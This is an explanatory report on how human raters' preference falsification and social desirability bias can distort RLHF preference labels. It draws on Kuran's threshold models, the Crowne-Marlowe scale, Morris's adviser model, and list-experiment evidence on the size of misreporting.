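# Preference falsification and social desirability bias in human feedback data for AI training

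## How human judgments become training data, and how people misreport their views

Preference falsification occurs when someone expresses a preference other than the one they privately hold because of pressure from other people. Social desirability bias is the broader tendency of respondents to give answers that they expect others to view favourably. Both matter to AI because developers train systems on human opinion. Companies train a system on text that people wrote for an audience, collect votes from its users, and pay people to compare its answers. If some of those people misreport what they think, the system can learn the misreport as though it were what people want.

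Suppose a user asks an AI system whether the law should let doctors help dying patients end their lives, and the system produces two answers. Answer A argues that it should. Answer B lists considerations on each side, suggests talking to a counsellor, and reaches no conclusion. A rater (a person who judges AI outputs, also called an annotator or labeler) finds A more honest and more useful. But she knows that someone at the contractor checks a sample of her work, and that nobody would ask her to explain choosing B, so she picks B. The dataset records that B beat A, exactly as it would if she had sincerely preferred B.

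### From a choice to a score

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Developers then shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They give the model a prompt and sample two or more responses. Raters compare the responses and say which is better, and each recorded judgment is called a preference label. The developers use these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a single numerical score. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, but both methods are based on the same statistical formula.

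Developers ask people to compare answers because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. He also describes preferences as what developers turn to when no right answer exists. This limits the problem of misreporting. In mathematics or programming, a developer can check the answer or run a test, so a rater's worry about her reputation has little effect. There is no such check for questions about assisted dying or which tone is kinder.

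Raters give their judgments in different forms. Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale with no tie, so they had to favor one response, while the public voting site Chatbot Arena let visitors declare a draw. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces these judgments to a chosen response and a rejected one before training on them.

The formula that turns such choices into scores dates from 1952 and bears the names of its inventors, Bradley and Terry:

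P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and P(A over B) is the chance that a rater chooses A. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 raters will choose A. A gap of zero gives 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives about 95. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result as 2 and 1.

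To fit a reward model, developers reverse this calculation and look for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1. The formula has no term for why they chose it, so anything that influenced their choices also affects the score. Developers then optimize heavily for this single number, which, according to Lambert, reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, but also the rater's psychology and culture and the interface she used.

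The justification for representing preferences with a single number comes from economics. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy certain axioms (for example, she can rank any two options and her rankings never form a circle). Lambert thinks that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, since preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular. Misreporting is a separate problem, because a rater with stable, consistent preferences could still produce a misleading score by reporting something other than what she prefers.

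### How psychologists came to measure the wish for approval

Comparing two answers on a screen resembles filling in a web survey, and survey researchers have studied errors in survey responses for decades. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, urge AI developers to learn from this research. They describe four steps in answering a question: a respondent understands it, searches her memory for relevant information, combines that information into an answer, and maps the answer onto the options offered. Errors can occur at every step. At the last one, a respondent who knows her true answer may change it to avoid revealing something sensitive, for example by clicking B when she prefers A.

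The comparison between survey respondents and labelers has limits, as Eckman and colleagues acknowledge. Survey researchers mostly ask people about themselves, whereas labelers usually judge something external, such as a photograph or a news article. Mislabeling a photograph is less embarrassing than admitting to a prejudice. Human feedback for AI falls somewhere in between, because raters are often asked for their own opinions.

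The measurement of social desirability began with personality tests. In 1953 the psychologist Allen L. Edwards had one group of college students rate how desirable various traits were and a second group say which traits described them. The more desirable the first group found a trait, the more of the second group claimed it, and the correlation was very high. This could mean that the students flattered themselves, or that most students really do have the traits that people approve of.

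Edwards later built a scale of 39 true-or-false items, which had the same ambiguity. He drew the items from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire for detecting mental disorders, and kept those whose desirability all ten judges agreed on. Crowne and Marlowe (1960) pointed out in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology* that a student who denies that her sleep is fitful and disturbed earns a point for social desirability, even though she may simply sleep well.

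To solve this, Crowne and Marlowe asked about conduct that the culture approves of but hardly anyone lives up to. For example, answering "true" to "I have never intensely disliked anyone" scores a point, as does answering "false" to "I like to gossip at times". A person might truthfully give the desirable answer to a few of these items, but someone who gives it to nearly all of them is either exceptionally virtuous or presenting herself that way. Crowne and Marlowe started with 50 items, dropped three on which their judges disagreed, tried the rest on 76 students, and kept the 33 that separated high scorers from low scorers. In a sample of 120 students, the average score was about 14 out of 33.

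The two scales measured rather different things, with a correlation of only 0.35. The Edwards scale correlated at −0.75 with a standard measure of anxiety, and the new one at −0.25. Crowne and Marlowe concluded that the Edwards scale had largely measured whether people admitted to symptoms. The samples were small (fewer than 40 students for the comparisons with the MMPI), but the differences were large and mostly in the same direction.

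The new scale's makers said it measured a need for approval. Looking back on the work in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Crowne (1983) reported that high scorers were also more conforming, more cautious and easier to persuade outside the test. If that carries over to paid rating work, two raters with the same private opinions could produce different labels because one of them minds disapproval more.

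Later researchers split the concept in two, a distinction most closely associated with the psychologist Delroy Paulhus. In their handbook chapter *The Self-Report Method*, Paulhus and Vazire use "impression management" for conscious favourable self-description, which includes exaggeration, faking and lying, and "self-deception" for the unconscious kind. The Paulhus lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* page traces this work to a 1984 paper. The rater in the example was managing an impression, since she knew that she preferred A. A different rater might have come to believe that she preferred B because she likes to think of herself as balanced. A guarantee of anonymity could plausibly change the first rater's answer, but there is little apparent reason for it to change the second's, since as far as she knows she has nothing to conceal.

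Paulhus and Vazire also distinguish temporary distortion from lasting distortion. A job applicant may exaggerate on one form because she badly wants the job, while some people present themselves favourably in every situation. They add that personality researchers and survey researchers have different concerns. Personality researchers study differences between people, so a bias that everyone shares equally does them little harm. Survey researchers want the true level of an opinion, so a shared bias is a serious problem for them. Developers who collect preference labels are mostly in the survey researchers' position. If every rater leans towards the respectable answer, the raters will agree with one another, and no check for disagreement will detect the bias.

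### Preference falsification and its neighbours

The economist and political scientist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification in a 1987 article and developed the idea in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, which describes how people weigh the discomfort of pretending against the reactions of others. A person's private preference is what she would choose or say if nobody could connect the answer to her. Her public preference is what she chooses or says when others can see it or may react. She falsifies her preference when perceived social pressure makes her public preference differ from her private one. The term is narrower than social desirability bias, which also covers self-deception and misreports about facts, such as whether someone voted. In this report, approval pressure means the part of a rater's choice that comes from how the choice will look to others rather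 than from her own view of the answers.

Several other behaviours can produce the same data as preference falsification, and the most similar is self-censorship. A person who self-censors keeps quiet, while a person who falsifies states a preference she does not hold. The difference is clear in conversation, but in rating work it depends partly on the software. Eckman and colleagues note that many labeling tasks offer no way to skip an item or answer "don't know". A rater who would rather say nothing about assisted dying must then give an answer, and will probably choose the safe one.

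Strategic voting is misleading, but it isn't a response to social pressure. A voter alone in the booth supports her second choice because her favourite cannot win. The equivalent in AI ratings would be a visitor to a public leaderboard who votes for a company's model to raise its ranking, regardless of which answer he preferred. This also corrupts the data, but privacy would not prevent it.

Demand effects are harder to distinguish from falsification. A demand effect is a change in answers that occurs because respondents guess what the person asking wants. Participants in a laboratory study may do this simply to be helpful. A rater may likewise give cautious answers because they suppose the company wants them, without fearing anyone's disapproval. In paid rating work, however, the people who set the question also judge the worker, so the wish to help and the wish to avoid a bad mark favor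 the same answer, and a researcher cannot tell from the label alone which motive produced it. To separate the two, the researcher would have to change who can see the answer while keeping the apparent purpose of the task the same.

Other raters simply follow the guidelines. A rater who chooses the more cautious response under guidelines that favor caution has answered correctly, but the question wasn't about her own opinion. Lambert lists whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values as one of the field's open problems.

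Preference falsification can also be confused with honest error, such as when a tired rater misreads answer A or overlooks its second paragraph. These errors tend to vary in direction, whereas pressure to win approval shifts answers one way. This is only a rough guide, because some careless habits also shift answers in a consistent direction. Eckman and colleagues, for example, describe respondents who save effort by taking the first acceptable option on the list. A person with no opinion on a question also cannot falsify one, however much her answer changes.

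### Three routes into training

Ratings are the most direct way for human judgments to become training data, and the opening example shows how this works. They come from ordinary users as well as paid labelers, but the two groups face different audiences, since a user who taps a thumbs-up at home has no supervisor.

Approval pressure can also act on the people who write the rating instructions. Before work begins, the company buying the labels agrees detailed guidelines with the vendor that employs the raters. In several pages of guidelines for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI told labelers how to rank responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI published the guidelines in 2022. Lambert says that outsiders normally never see such documents, and calls this one "the spec that actually shapes the labels". If guideline writers choose a rule because they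 could defend it to a journalist, but privately think it a poor rule, then even sincere raters will carry the writers' misreport into the data.

Online text is used in training before any rater has seen the model. People write posts, reviews and comments knowing that friends, employers and strangers may read them, so they leave much unsaid. A model trained to predict this text learns what people were willing to write, which may differ from what they think.

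In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) similarly think it likely that human biases enter language models through human-created data, fine-tuning on instructions devised by people, and RLHF. This is a premise of their work. Their experiments looked for 30 reasoning biases in 20 finished models and found each bias in at least some of them, but did not test how the biases got there.

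### Four views of the problem

People who accept everything so far can still disagree about what the rater did when she chose B, and about how much it matters. Some think a rating is a public statement like any other, so a large set of ratings can show a majority for something that most of the raters privately reject. Others think people mostly answer truthfully when nobody can trace the answer to them, so the distortion is small wherever raters work in private. Others doubt that raters usually have anything to hide, because they often have no settled preference until the question makes them form one. And some would say the rater chose well, because an AI system should learn the preferences people are willing to defend in public.

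## The view that ratings are public statements which can hide private opinions

Kuran developed his theory to explain why people publicly support governments and policies they privately dislike. Someone who sees ratings as public statements would apply the same theory to a rater who prefers answer A but clicks B.

The theory began with open voting, where everyone can see each other's votes. Kuran (1987), in *Chameleon voters and public choice*, described pressure groups competing for the support of voters who each know what they would choose in a secret ballot. A voter publicly supports something else when the social benefit outweighs the harm to her integrity. A policy that few people privately favour can therefore win strong public support. A secret ballot would prevent this, and Kuran also considered why a society might decline to adopt one.

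### Reputation against integrity

In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran assumes that a person deciding what to say in public cares about the outcome, her reputation and her integrity. For example, a supporter of school reform wants the reform to happen and wants her neighbours to think well of her. She also feels resentful or humiliated if she has to praise a curriculum she thinks is failing.

The outcome usually has no effect on what she says. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, leaves it out of his formula altogether, because in a large society one person's declaration almost never decides anything. She will live under the same policy whichever side she takes, so only reputation and integrity remain:

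V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here x is her private preference, on a line from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's), and y is the preference she declares. V is the satisfaction she gets from declaring y. R is the part of V that comes from her reputation, and N is the part that comes from integrity. N is greatest when y equals x and shrinks as the two move apart.

R rises with the share of people who publicly take the same side. Kuran attributes this to the company, support and sense of importance that members of a movement give one another. In the book he adds that the members of each camp also hand out the rewards and punishments, so a bigger camp puts more pressure on everyone else.

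For example, suppose the reputational benefit of joining a side equals the share of people who publicly support it, and integrity is worth 1 to someone who says exactly what she thinks and 0 to someone who says the reverse. Call the opposition's expected share S. A woman at x = 0.7, who leans towards the opposition, gets S + 0.7 from declaring for it and (1 − S) + 0.3 from declaring for the government, so she does better with the opposition once S exceeds 0.3. She will publicly back the government if she expects 20% of people to support the opposition, and the opposition if she expects 40%, though her private opinion is the same. If integrity mattered twice as much to her, she would switch at 10%.

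A man at x = 0.3, who leans towards the government, would hold out until the opposition had 70%. Kuran uses this feature of the model to explain why some supporters of the Shah of Iran stayed loyal even after his fall, at great risk to themselves. An earlier theory of revolution by the economist Gordon Tullock has no integrity term. In it, people join whichever side offers more, so with these numbers everyone would change sides at 50%, whatever they privately thought.

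### Ten people with almost the same opinions

The point at which a person switches is their threshold, a term that both Kuran and the sociologist Mark Granovetter use. Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group they would have to see join first. An instigator has a threshold of 0%, and someone who would never riot has a threshold of 100%.

Kuran's 1991 article *Now out of Never*, on the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe, applies this to a society of ten people. Their thresholds for public dissent are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The person with a threshold of 0 dissents whatever the others do, which brings public dissent to 10%. Everyone else needs to see at least 20%, so dissent spreads no further.

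If the second person's threshold falls from 20 to 10, perhaps because she has had another unpleasant encounter with an official, the 10% already dissenting is enough for her to join them. Her dissent raises the share to 20%, which is enough for the third person, who raises it to 30%, which is enough for the fourth. This continues until nine of the ten are dissenting and only the person with a threshold of 100 stays out.

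The example gives the opposite result if six of the original ten become much more willing to dissent and their thresholds fall to 20. Public dissent remains at 10%, because still nobody else will dissent when only the instigator does.

| Change to the group | Thresholds (%) | Average threshold | Public dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 10% |
| One person moves from 20 to 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 90% |
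| Six people move to 20 | 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 100 | 26 | 10% |

So a tiny change in what people are willing to do can reverse the public record, and a large change can leave it as it was. The record can also differ when private opinions are the same. The unchanged group would stay at 90% dissent if it started there, since each of the nine dissenters would see at least 80% of the group dissenting. Kuran makes the same point with a continuous version of the model. In one of his diagrams, a single set of private preferences can lead to either no public opposition or 80%, depending on what people expect. Opposition shrinks if people expect it to get less than half, and grows if they expect more than half.

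A count of public statements depends on both people's private opinions and what they expected one another to say, and it is impossible to separate the two using the count alone. This is the most worrying part of the theory for anyone who collects opinions.

### What pretending does to knowledge and policy

A person who pretends to like a policy usually has to misreport facts as well, which Kuran calls knowledge falsification. A school reformer who praises the existing curriculum, for example, has to justify her praise, so she may cite evidence she does not believe and leave out failures she has seen. Her listeners then misjudge her preferences and also miss out on her knowledge.

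Kuran thinks this damage can outlast the pressure that caused it. People can work out only a few questions for themselves, so they take most of what they know from public discussion. If one generation hides its objections to an institution, the next hears only what its elders felt safe saying and may come to support the institution sincerely. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a teaching page on these ideas, gives the example of someone who may never think about whether women should have the same education as men because they have never heard the idea. By that stage, a secret ballot would show real support for the institution, because nobody would still be hiding objections to it.

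Kuran uses the term collective conservatism for when a society keeps policies that it would reject in a secret vote. Suppose a vocal minority starts to shame the supporters of a reform, and some of them pretend to be content with things as they are. The reform now looks less popular than it is, which makes the remaining supporters more reluctant to speak. A clear majority can end up publicly opposing the reform even though a clear majority privately wants it. Secret-ballot elections limit the problem, but Kuran considers them an imperfect remedy because every serious candidate may take the same safe position, and a vote for a party does not reveal which of its policies the voter likes.

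Michaeli and Spiro (2014) modeled people with different private preferences who put pressure on one another while taking public positions. In this model, a norm that was biased relative to private opinion could arise and persist with no outside authority enforcing it, and it was often more durable than a representative norm.

### Revolutions as evidence

Kuran's own evidence is mostly historical, such as the Iranian Revolution, which surprised almost everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah went into exile, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. In the spring of 1978, the Ayatollah Khomeini publicly predicted the Shah's fall but told close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran argues that both were misled because Iranians had been hiding their opinions. When the Shah founded a new political party, most politically significant Iranians rushed to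 join it, and many later said that they had resented having to.

The later testimony is weak evidence by Kuran's own theory. He observes that after a revolution people have good reason to exaggerate how early they turned against the old government. An official who happily joined the party in 1975 would be wise to say in 1980 that he had hated it. If people falsify their preferences under pressure, they will do so under the new government too, and historians will then overestimate the earlier opposition.

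A more general objection is that the theory can explain anything after the fact. If a government falls, people must have been hiding their opposition, and if it survives, the thresholds must have been in the wrong order. Nobody can check these explanations, because nobody observed the thresholds. Kuran accepts in his reply, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), that the theory cannot predict when a revolution will occur. He argues that it instead predicts more surprises, because people who hide their preferences also hide the information a forecaster would need. A theory that accurately predicted future revolutions, including their timing, would refute him.

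This makes the theory refutable, but the test is weak because revolutions might be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to hidden opinions. Kuran himself recounts that in Petrograd in February 1917, a food queue, a lockout, off-duty soldiers and a Women's Day march happened to put crowds on the streets on the same day. People might have failed to predict that even if everyone had spoken honestly.

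Later work with simulations and threshold models gives mixed support. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) had to refine Kuran's theory to simulate it on a computer. Cascades in the refined version were rare but sweeping, as Kuran had described. Macy and Evtushenko found that outcomes can become more predictable when people sometimes act on impulse, especially in large groups. The ten-person example suggests why. If either person with a threshold of 20 spoke out on a whim, dissent would reach 20% and the rest would follow. Among ten people this might never happen, but among ten thousand someone is likely to do it, and the result then depends less on one person's exact threshold and more on what people want. The extreme sensitivity to small differences that Kuran described may partly reflect the small, perfectly consistent group in the example.

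### Experiments that compare private and public answers

A better test is to ask similar people the same question and vary who can see the answer. The economist Luca Braghieri did this in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2024), which asked college students for their views on sensitive social and political topics. He randomly assigned some students to answer in private and others to answer expecting that fellow students might see what they said. Because the assignment was random, a systematic difference between the groups cannot come from a difference in their opinions.

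Students with an audience gave answers closer to the positions that were more acceptable on campus. Braghieri also found that the public answers were less informative than the private ones, which a uniform shift would not have caused. If every student had moved two points along a ten-point scale, a reader could subtract two and recover the private opinions. Information is lost when only some students shift their answers, because students who disagree can then give the same public answer. He also found that audiences only partly allowed for the distortion.

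This is good evidence for the theory's basic claim because it doesn't depend on later testimony or guesses about thresholds. It is less clear how far it applies to raters. Students live among the people who might judge them, and opinions on campus controversies affect friendships. The person who sees a rater's answers is usually a stranger, but may control her income.

A study in Saudi Arabia examined the other part of Kuran's theory, what people expect of one another. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a view but believe that most others accept it. Preference falsification can cause this, because people judge private opinion by what they hear in public. Pluralistic ignorance then leads to more falsification, because each person overestimates the disapproval they would face. It can also arise when people stay silent, without anyone misstating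 their views.

Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott reported the study in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). They recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh, where husbands usually had the final say over whether their wives worked. The men attended sessions of about 30, often with others from their own neighbourhood. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about how many others in the session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low. (A list experiment, which hides each person's answer inside a count, also found majority support.)

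The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not. A few months later, about 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6% in the other group. About 6% of the wives in the informed group had had an interview, compared with 1% in the other group. The difference in employment was small and could have been due to chance.

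In Kuran's terms, the researchers raised the support that each man expected, and some men crossed their thresholds. Their opinions may have stayed the same, or some may have changed their minds on learning what their neighbours thought, as someone might try a restaurant because it is full. The shift, from 23% to 32%, was also well short of the jump from 10% to 90% in the ten-person example. The study supports the claim that people act on mistaken beliefs about one another, but gives much less support to the idea that correcting those beliefs sets off a cascade.

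### An honest adviser who fears looking biased

A rater is more likely to worry about the opinion of one reviewer than about a crowd, which is what worries Kuran's citizens. The economist Stephen Morris analysed a situation closer to the rater's in "Political Correctness" (2001). An adviser knows something useful and wants exactly what the person she is advising wants, but that person cannot be sure of this because some advisers are biased.

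Morris's motivating example was a social scientist who advises a policymaker on affirmative action. She has no racial prejudice, and her evidence suggests a particular programme does not work. The policymaker knows that a prejudiced adviser would also recommend against the programme, whatever the evidence. Suppose 50 of 100 advisers are prejudiced and always recommend against it. The other 50 are honest, and half of them find evidence against it. If all the honest advisers report what they found, 75 advisers recommend against the programme and 50 of those are prejudiced, so an adviser who recommends against it has a two-in-three chance of being prejudiced, while one who recommends it has no chance.

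An honest adviser with unwelcome evidence can protect her reputation by recommending the programme anyway. If 15 of the 25 advisers in her position do this, 60 advisers still recommend against it, and the chance that any one of them is prejudiced rises to five in six. The ten who still tell the truth now look worse, so they have a stronger reason to stop. Morris proved that if advisers care enough about their reputations, their advice conveys no information.

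He also showed that the adviser does not need to be vain or timid to mislead people. In a version where she gives advice repeatedly, she misleads them now to protect her reputation, which she cares about only because she wants them to listen to her good advice later.

A rater who compares answers on assisted dying can be in the same position. She may have good reasons for choosing answer A, but a campaigner for assisted dying would choose it too, as might someone who hadn't read answer B. If the reviewer sees only the choice, choosing A makes her look a little more like those people, a risk she can avoid by choosing B. She might reasonably decide that it's worth giving one false label to stay on the project, where most of her labels will be honest. If the other conscientious raters reason the same way, the labels on this question will be weak evidence of which answer they thought better.

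### The rater's audience and the tasks it affects

AI researchers have rarely made this argument in Kuran's terms. The AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses Kuran's book in his 2025 essay *Power Lies Trembling*, but uses it to explain coups and social change. Kuran wrote about citizens, and the argument about raters is an inference from his theory and from experiments on other groups. Some caution is sensible when extending a theory this way. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, complained that popular accounts of social media in the Arab Spring had lost important parts of Granovetter's model.

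Parts of the theory fit rating work well. Kuran leaves the outcome out of his formula because one person's declaration hardly affects it, and the same is true of one label among many thousands. A rater who would like AI systems to speak more frankly about death does almost nothing to bring that about by clicking A. Kuran also assumes that everyone sides with one of two parties, which he admits is a simplification. In rating work this is often literally true, because a rater has to pick one of the answers on the screen and cannot substitute the one she would have liked.

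The desire to be true to one's own opinions probably matters less in rating than in politics. Choosing a response one thinks is worse, in one of dozens of comparisons, is a much smaller betrayal of oneself than denouncing a friend or marching for a government one hates, and the rater may have forgotten it by the next screen. This makes falsification easier, because even a slight worry about reputation could outweigh the rater's reluctance to misstate a preference.

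A rater's audience includes the reviewer who checks samples of her work and the company that buys the labels. The penalty might be a lower quality score, an awkward request for an explanation, or less future work. Some projects may also compare her with other raters. In that case, she gains more from choosing an answer when she expects more people to choose it, just as R rises in Kuran's model. Someone who votes on a public leaderboard from home has hardly any audience, so the theory predicts little falsification there.

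Social pressure can distort a label only if the rater has some idea which answer her audience would prefer. If two answers explain photosynthesis equally well in different styles, neither is the safer choice. The risk is greatest when the subject is contested and one answer is obviously safe, as with questions about religion, race, sex or politics, and borderline requests where one answer helps and the other refuses. Requests for criticism may also carry this risk. A rater might privately think that a user's novel is bad and that the blunt answer would help him more, but still choose the gentle one because nobody would call her unkind for it.

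If even a minority of raters hide their opinions, the labels could show a majority that does not exist. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters privately prefer A, but 20 of those 60 click B to be safe. The dataset then shows 60 votes for B and 40 for A.

If raters must give a written reason, knowledge falsification may follow. The rater who clicked B to avoid trouble can hardly give that as her reason, so she writes that A took sides on a sensitive issue. The developer then has 60 votes for B and sensible-looking reasons for them. Someone who later revises the guidelines might read those reasons and add an explicit preference for B. A rule could then survive even though most of the raters thought it a poor one, which would be a small case of collective conservatism.

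Cascades are the part of Kuran's theory that applies least well to raters. In the ten-person example, each dissenter encourages the next because everyone can see how many have spoken. Raters mostly work alone and do not see one another's choices as they are made, so they have to guess what others think from the guidelines, worked examples and the feedback they receive. One bold rater who chooses A therefore encourages nobody, and there is no reason to expect a sudden reversal in the labels. The same isolation also prevents raters from discovering that most of them agree. Citizens who hide their views may learn from a secret ballot that they are in the majority, but raters have no equivalent unless the developer arranges one.

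Kuran's formula also implies that the problem should disappear when nobody can connect a rater with her choice. She then earns the same reputation by clicking A as by clicking B, so R no longer affects the decision, and even a weak preference for honesty is enough to make her choose A.

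## The view that misreporting is small when answers are private

Paid raters already work in conditions close to those where Kuran's formula predicts honest answers. A rater usually works alone and under an identification number, and judging a piece of text is less personal than telling an interviewer that she takes drugs. If people mostly answer truthfully in such conditions, approval pressure causes little error in preference labels, and developers would do better to worry about tired raters and vague guidelines.

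Nearly all the evidence for this view comes from surveys, which is a weakness. But survey researchers have compared direct answers with answers collected by methods that better protect privacy hundreds of times, and some of their respondents answered questions online for small payments, which is quite similar to rating AI responses.

### Four conditions for misreporting

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, tried to work out when people have a reason to misreport. They define sensitivity bias as the difference between people's answers to a direct question on a sensitive topic and their true answers. If 55% of people say they hold a view and 40% do, the bias is +15 percentage points. Blair et al. prefer this term to "social desirability bias" because the older term doesn't specify who desires the answer, and because some people lie out of fear of a fine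 or a beating.

According to their social reference theory, a respondent gives an answer with this kind of bias if and only if four things are true:

1. She has someone in mind as she answers, whom they call a social referent. This could be an interviewer, a spouse, an employer, the government or herself.
2. She believes that the referent can work out her answer, exactly or roughly.
3. She believes that the referent prefers a particular answer.
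4. She believes that giving a different answer would have a cost for her or for others, such as embarrassment, lost money or violence.

All four depend on what the respondent believes. A rater who wrongly believes that a manager reads every label is under as much pressure as one who has good reason to believe it.

Most paid raters could name a referent, meaning someone whose reaction they have in mind when they answer, because someone reviews their work and someone pays for it. Blair and colleagues mention research on Russian voters who may have had their employer in mind, since employers have special ways to retaliate.

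It is less clear whether the referent can find out a rater's answer. An identification number hides her name from the public, but the vendor can still link the number to her account and pay. If she thinks reviewers check one label in fifty, she may reasonably assume that they will never see this one.

Most comparisons probably don't meet the third condition, because neither answer is obviously safer. But on a contested subject such as assisted dying, a rater can guess fairly well which answer her reviewer would prefer.

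A disapproved answer causes a rater little embarrassment if the stranger reading it knows only her number, but losing work over it could be serious.

So the theory predicts misreporting in a limited set of cases. Suppose that one comparison in ten meets all four conditions, and that one rater in ten changes her choice when it does. Then one label in a hundred is false, and a developer measuring the dataset's overall quality would hardly notice. A critic could reply that the false labels would all concern contested subjects and could still change what a model learns to say about them.

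### How a list experiment works

To measure misreporting, researchers need to learn how common a view is without asking anyone to admit to it. In the list experiment, which Judith Droitcour Miller introduced in her 1984 dissertation, people report only how many items on a list apply to them.

The researcher writes, say, four harmless statements, such as "I read a newspaper most days", and divides the respondents at random into two groups. One group sees only these statements, while the other also sees a sensitive one, such as "I think the law should let doctors help dying patients end their lives". Everyone reports how many statements are true of them, but not which ones. A person who answers "three" has usually revealed nothing about assisted dying.

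Because chance decided who saw which list, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to the average count in both groups. Any remaining difference comes from the sensitive statement:

share who hold the view = average count with the long list − average count with the short list

Suppose the averages are 2.50 and 2.10. The difference is 0.40, so about 40% of people hold the view. If 55% say they hold it when asked directly, the estimated bias is 55 − 40 = 15 points. If nobody who holds the view denied it, those 15 points come from the 60% who don't hold it, which means a quarter of them claimed to.

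The method does not protect a rater for whom all five statements are true, because she has to answer "five", which reveals that the sensitive statement is true of her. It also hides answers only from other people, so it cannot detect a bias that comes from how a rater likes to see herself. A rater who has persuaded herself that she prefers the balanced answer would count it as her preference on the list too.

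The estimates are also very imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the standard error of the difference is

√(1²/1000 + 1²/1000) ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5 percentage points. The 40% in the example could therefore easily be anything from 31% to 49%. A direct question to 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the estimated bias of 15 points has a 95% interval from about 6 to 24. Had the estimate been 5 points, the researcher could not have distinguished it from zero.

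List experiments are less precise than direct questions because only half of the sample sees the sensitive statement, and people's answers to the harmless ones add noise. Blair and colleagues calculated that with typical lists and 2,000 people, a list experiment has 14 times the variance of a direct question. A researcher would therefore need a list experiment with 28,000 people to match the precision of asking 2,000 directly.

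A survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election illustrates the method. The harmless items were about the campaign, such as whether politicians had put up posters nearby. The researchers added an item about receiving money from a party or politician for one group, and an item about having voted for someone because of the money for another. The list and the direct question gave similar figures for receiving money, but the list gave a clearly higher figure for voting because of it. Apparently people were willing to admit that a politician had paid them, but less willing to admit that the money had influenced their vote.

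The counts in the Kenyan data also show the imprecision. They imply that about 20% of voters received money and about 23% voted a certain way because of it, but the second group can't be larger than the first. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### Thirty years of list experiments

Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment run by the end of 2017, published or not, and found 487 in 154 papers. For 264 of these, they had a direct question to compare with the list and a prediction about which way people would misreport. The table gives their results in percentage points. A positive number means that more people gave the answer when asked directly than the list experiment implied. The last column gives the range in which they expect 95% of the true biases in individual settings to fall.

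| Topic and predicted misreporting | Studies | Average bias | 95% interval for the average | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying (too few admit it) | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 | −25 to 8 |
| Voter turnout (too many claim it) | 10 | +7 | −1 to 14 | −12 to 26 |
| Racial prejudice (too few admit it) | 9 | +4 | −2 to 9 | −5 to 12 |
| Religious prejudice (too few admit it) | 12 | −1 | −7 to 4 | −12 to 9 |
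| Attitudes to gay people (too few admit the sensitive answer) | 16 | −1 | −8 to 6 | −22 to 20 |
| Attitudes to gay people (too many claim the approved answer) | 5 | −2 | −19 to 14 | −31 to 27 |
| Authoritarian regimes (too few admit opposition) | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 | −31 to 16 |
| Authoritarian regimes (too many claim support) | 21 | +14 | 7 to 21 | −14 to 42 |
| All studies predicting too few | 196 | −4 | −5 to −2 | −26 to 19 |
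| All studies predicting too many | 68 | +12 | 8 to 15 | −13 to 36 |

(Some sentences in the original article give slightly different figures. *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrects them to agree with the article's own table, and none of the corrections changes a conclusion.)

The results on prejudice are the best evidence for the view that private misreporting is small. Most people would expect respondents to hide racism from a researcher, and Blair and colleagues write that the low figures surprised them. They suggest either that people hold the views they report, at least on the narrow questions asked, or that the list fails to protect respondents as intended. Race, religion and sexuality are also among the subjects on which a rater is most likely to see one answer as safer. If people report their opinions on these subjects honestly in surveys, they may well do so when comparing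 two AI answers.

Blair and colleagues report that the biases are typically smaller than 10 points. That fits most topics, but the average was 12 points in studies where researchers expected people to overreport the approved answer, the kind of misreporting that would affect raters. Nearly a third of those studies were about authoritarian governments, which helps explain the high average.

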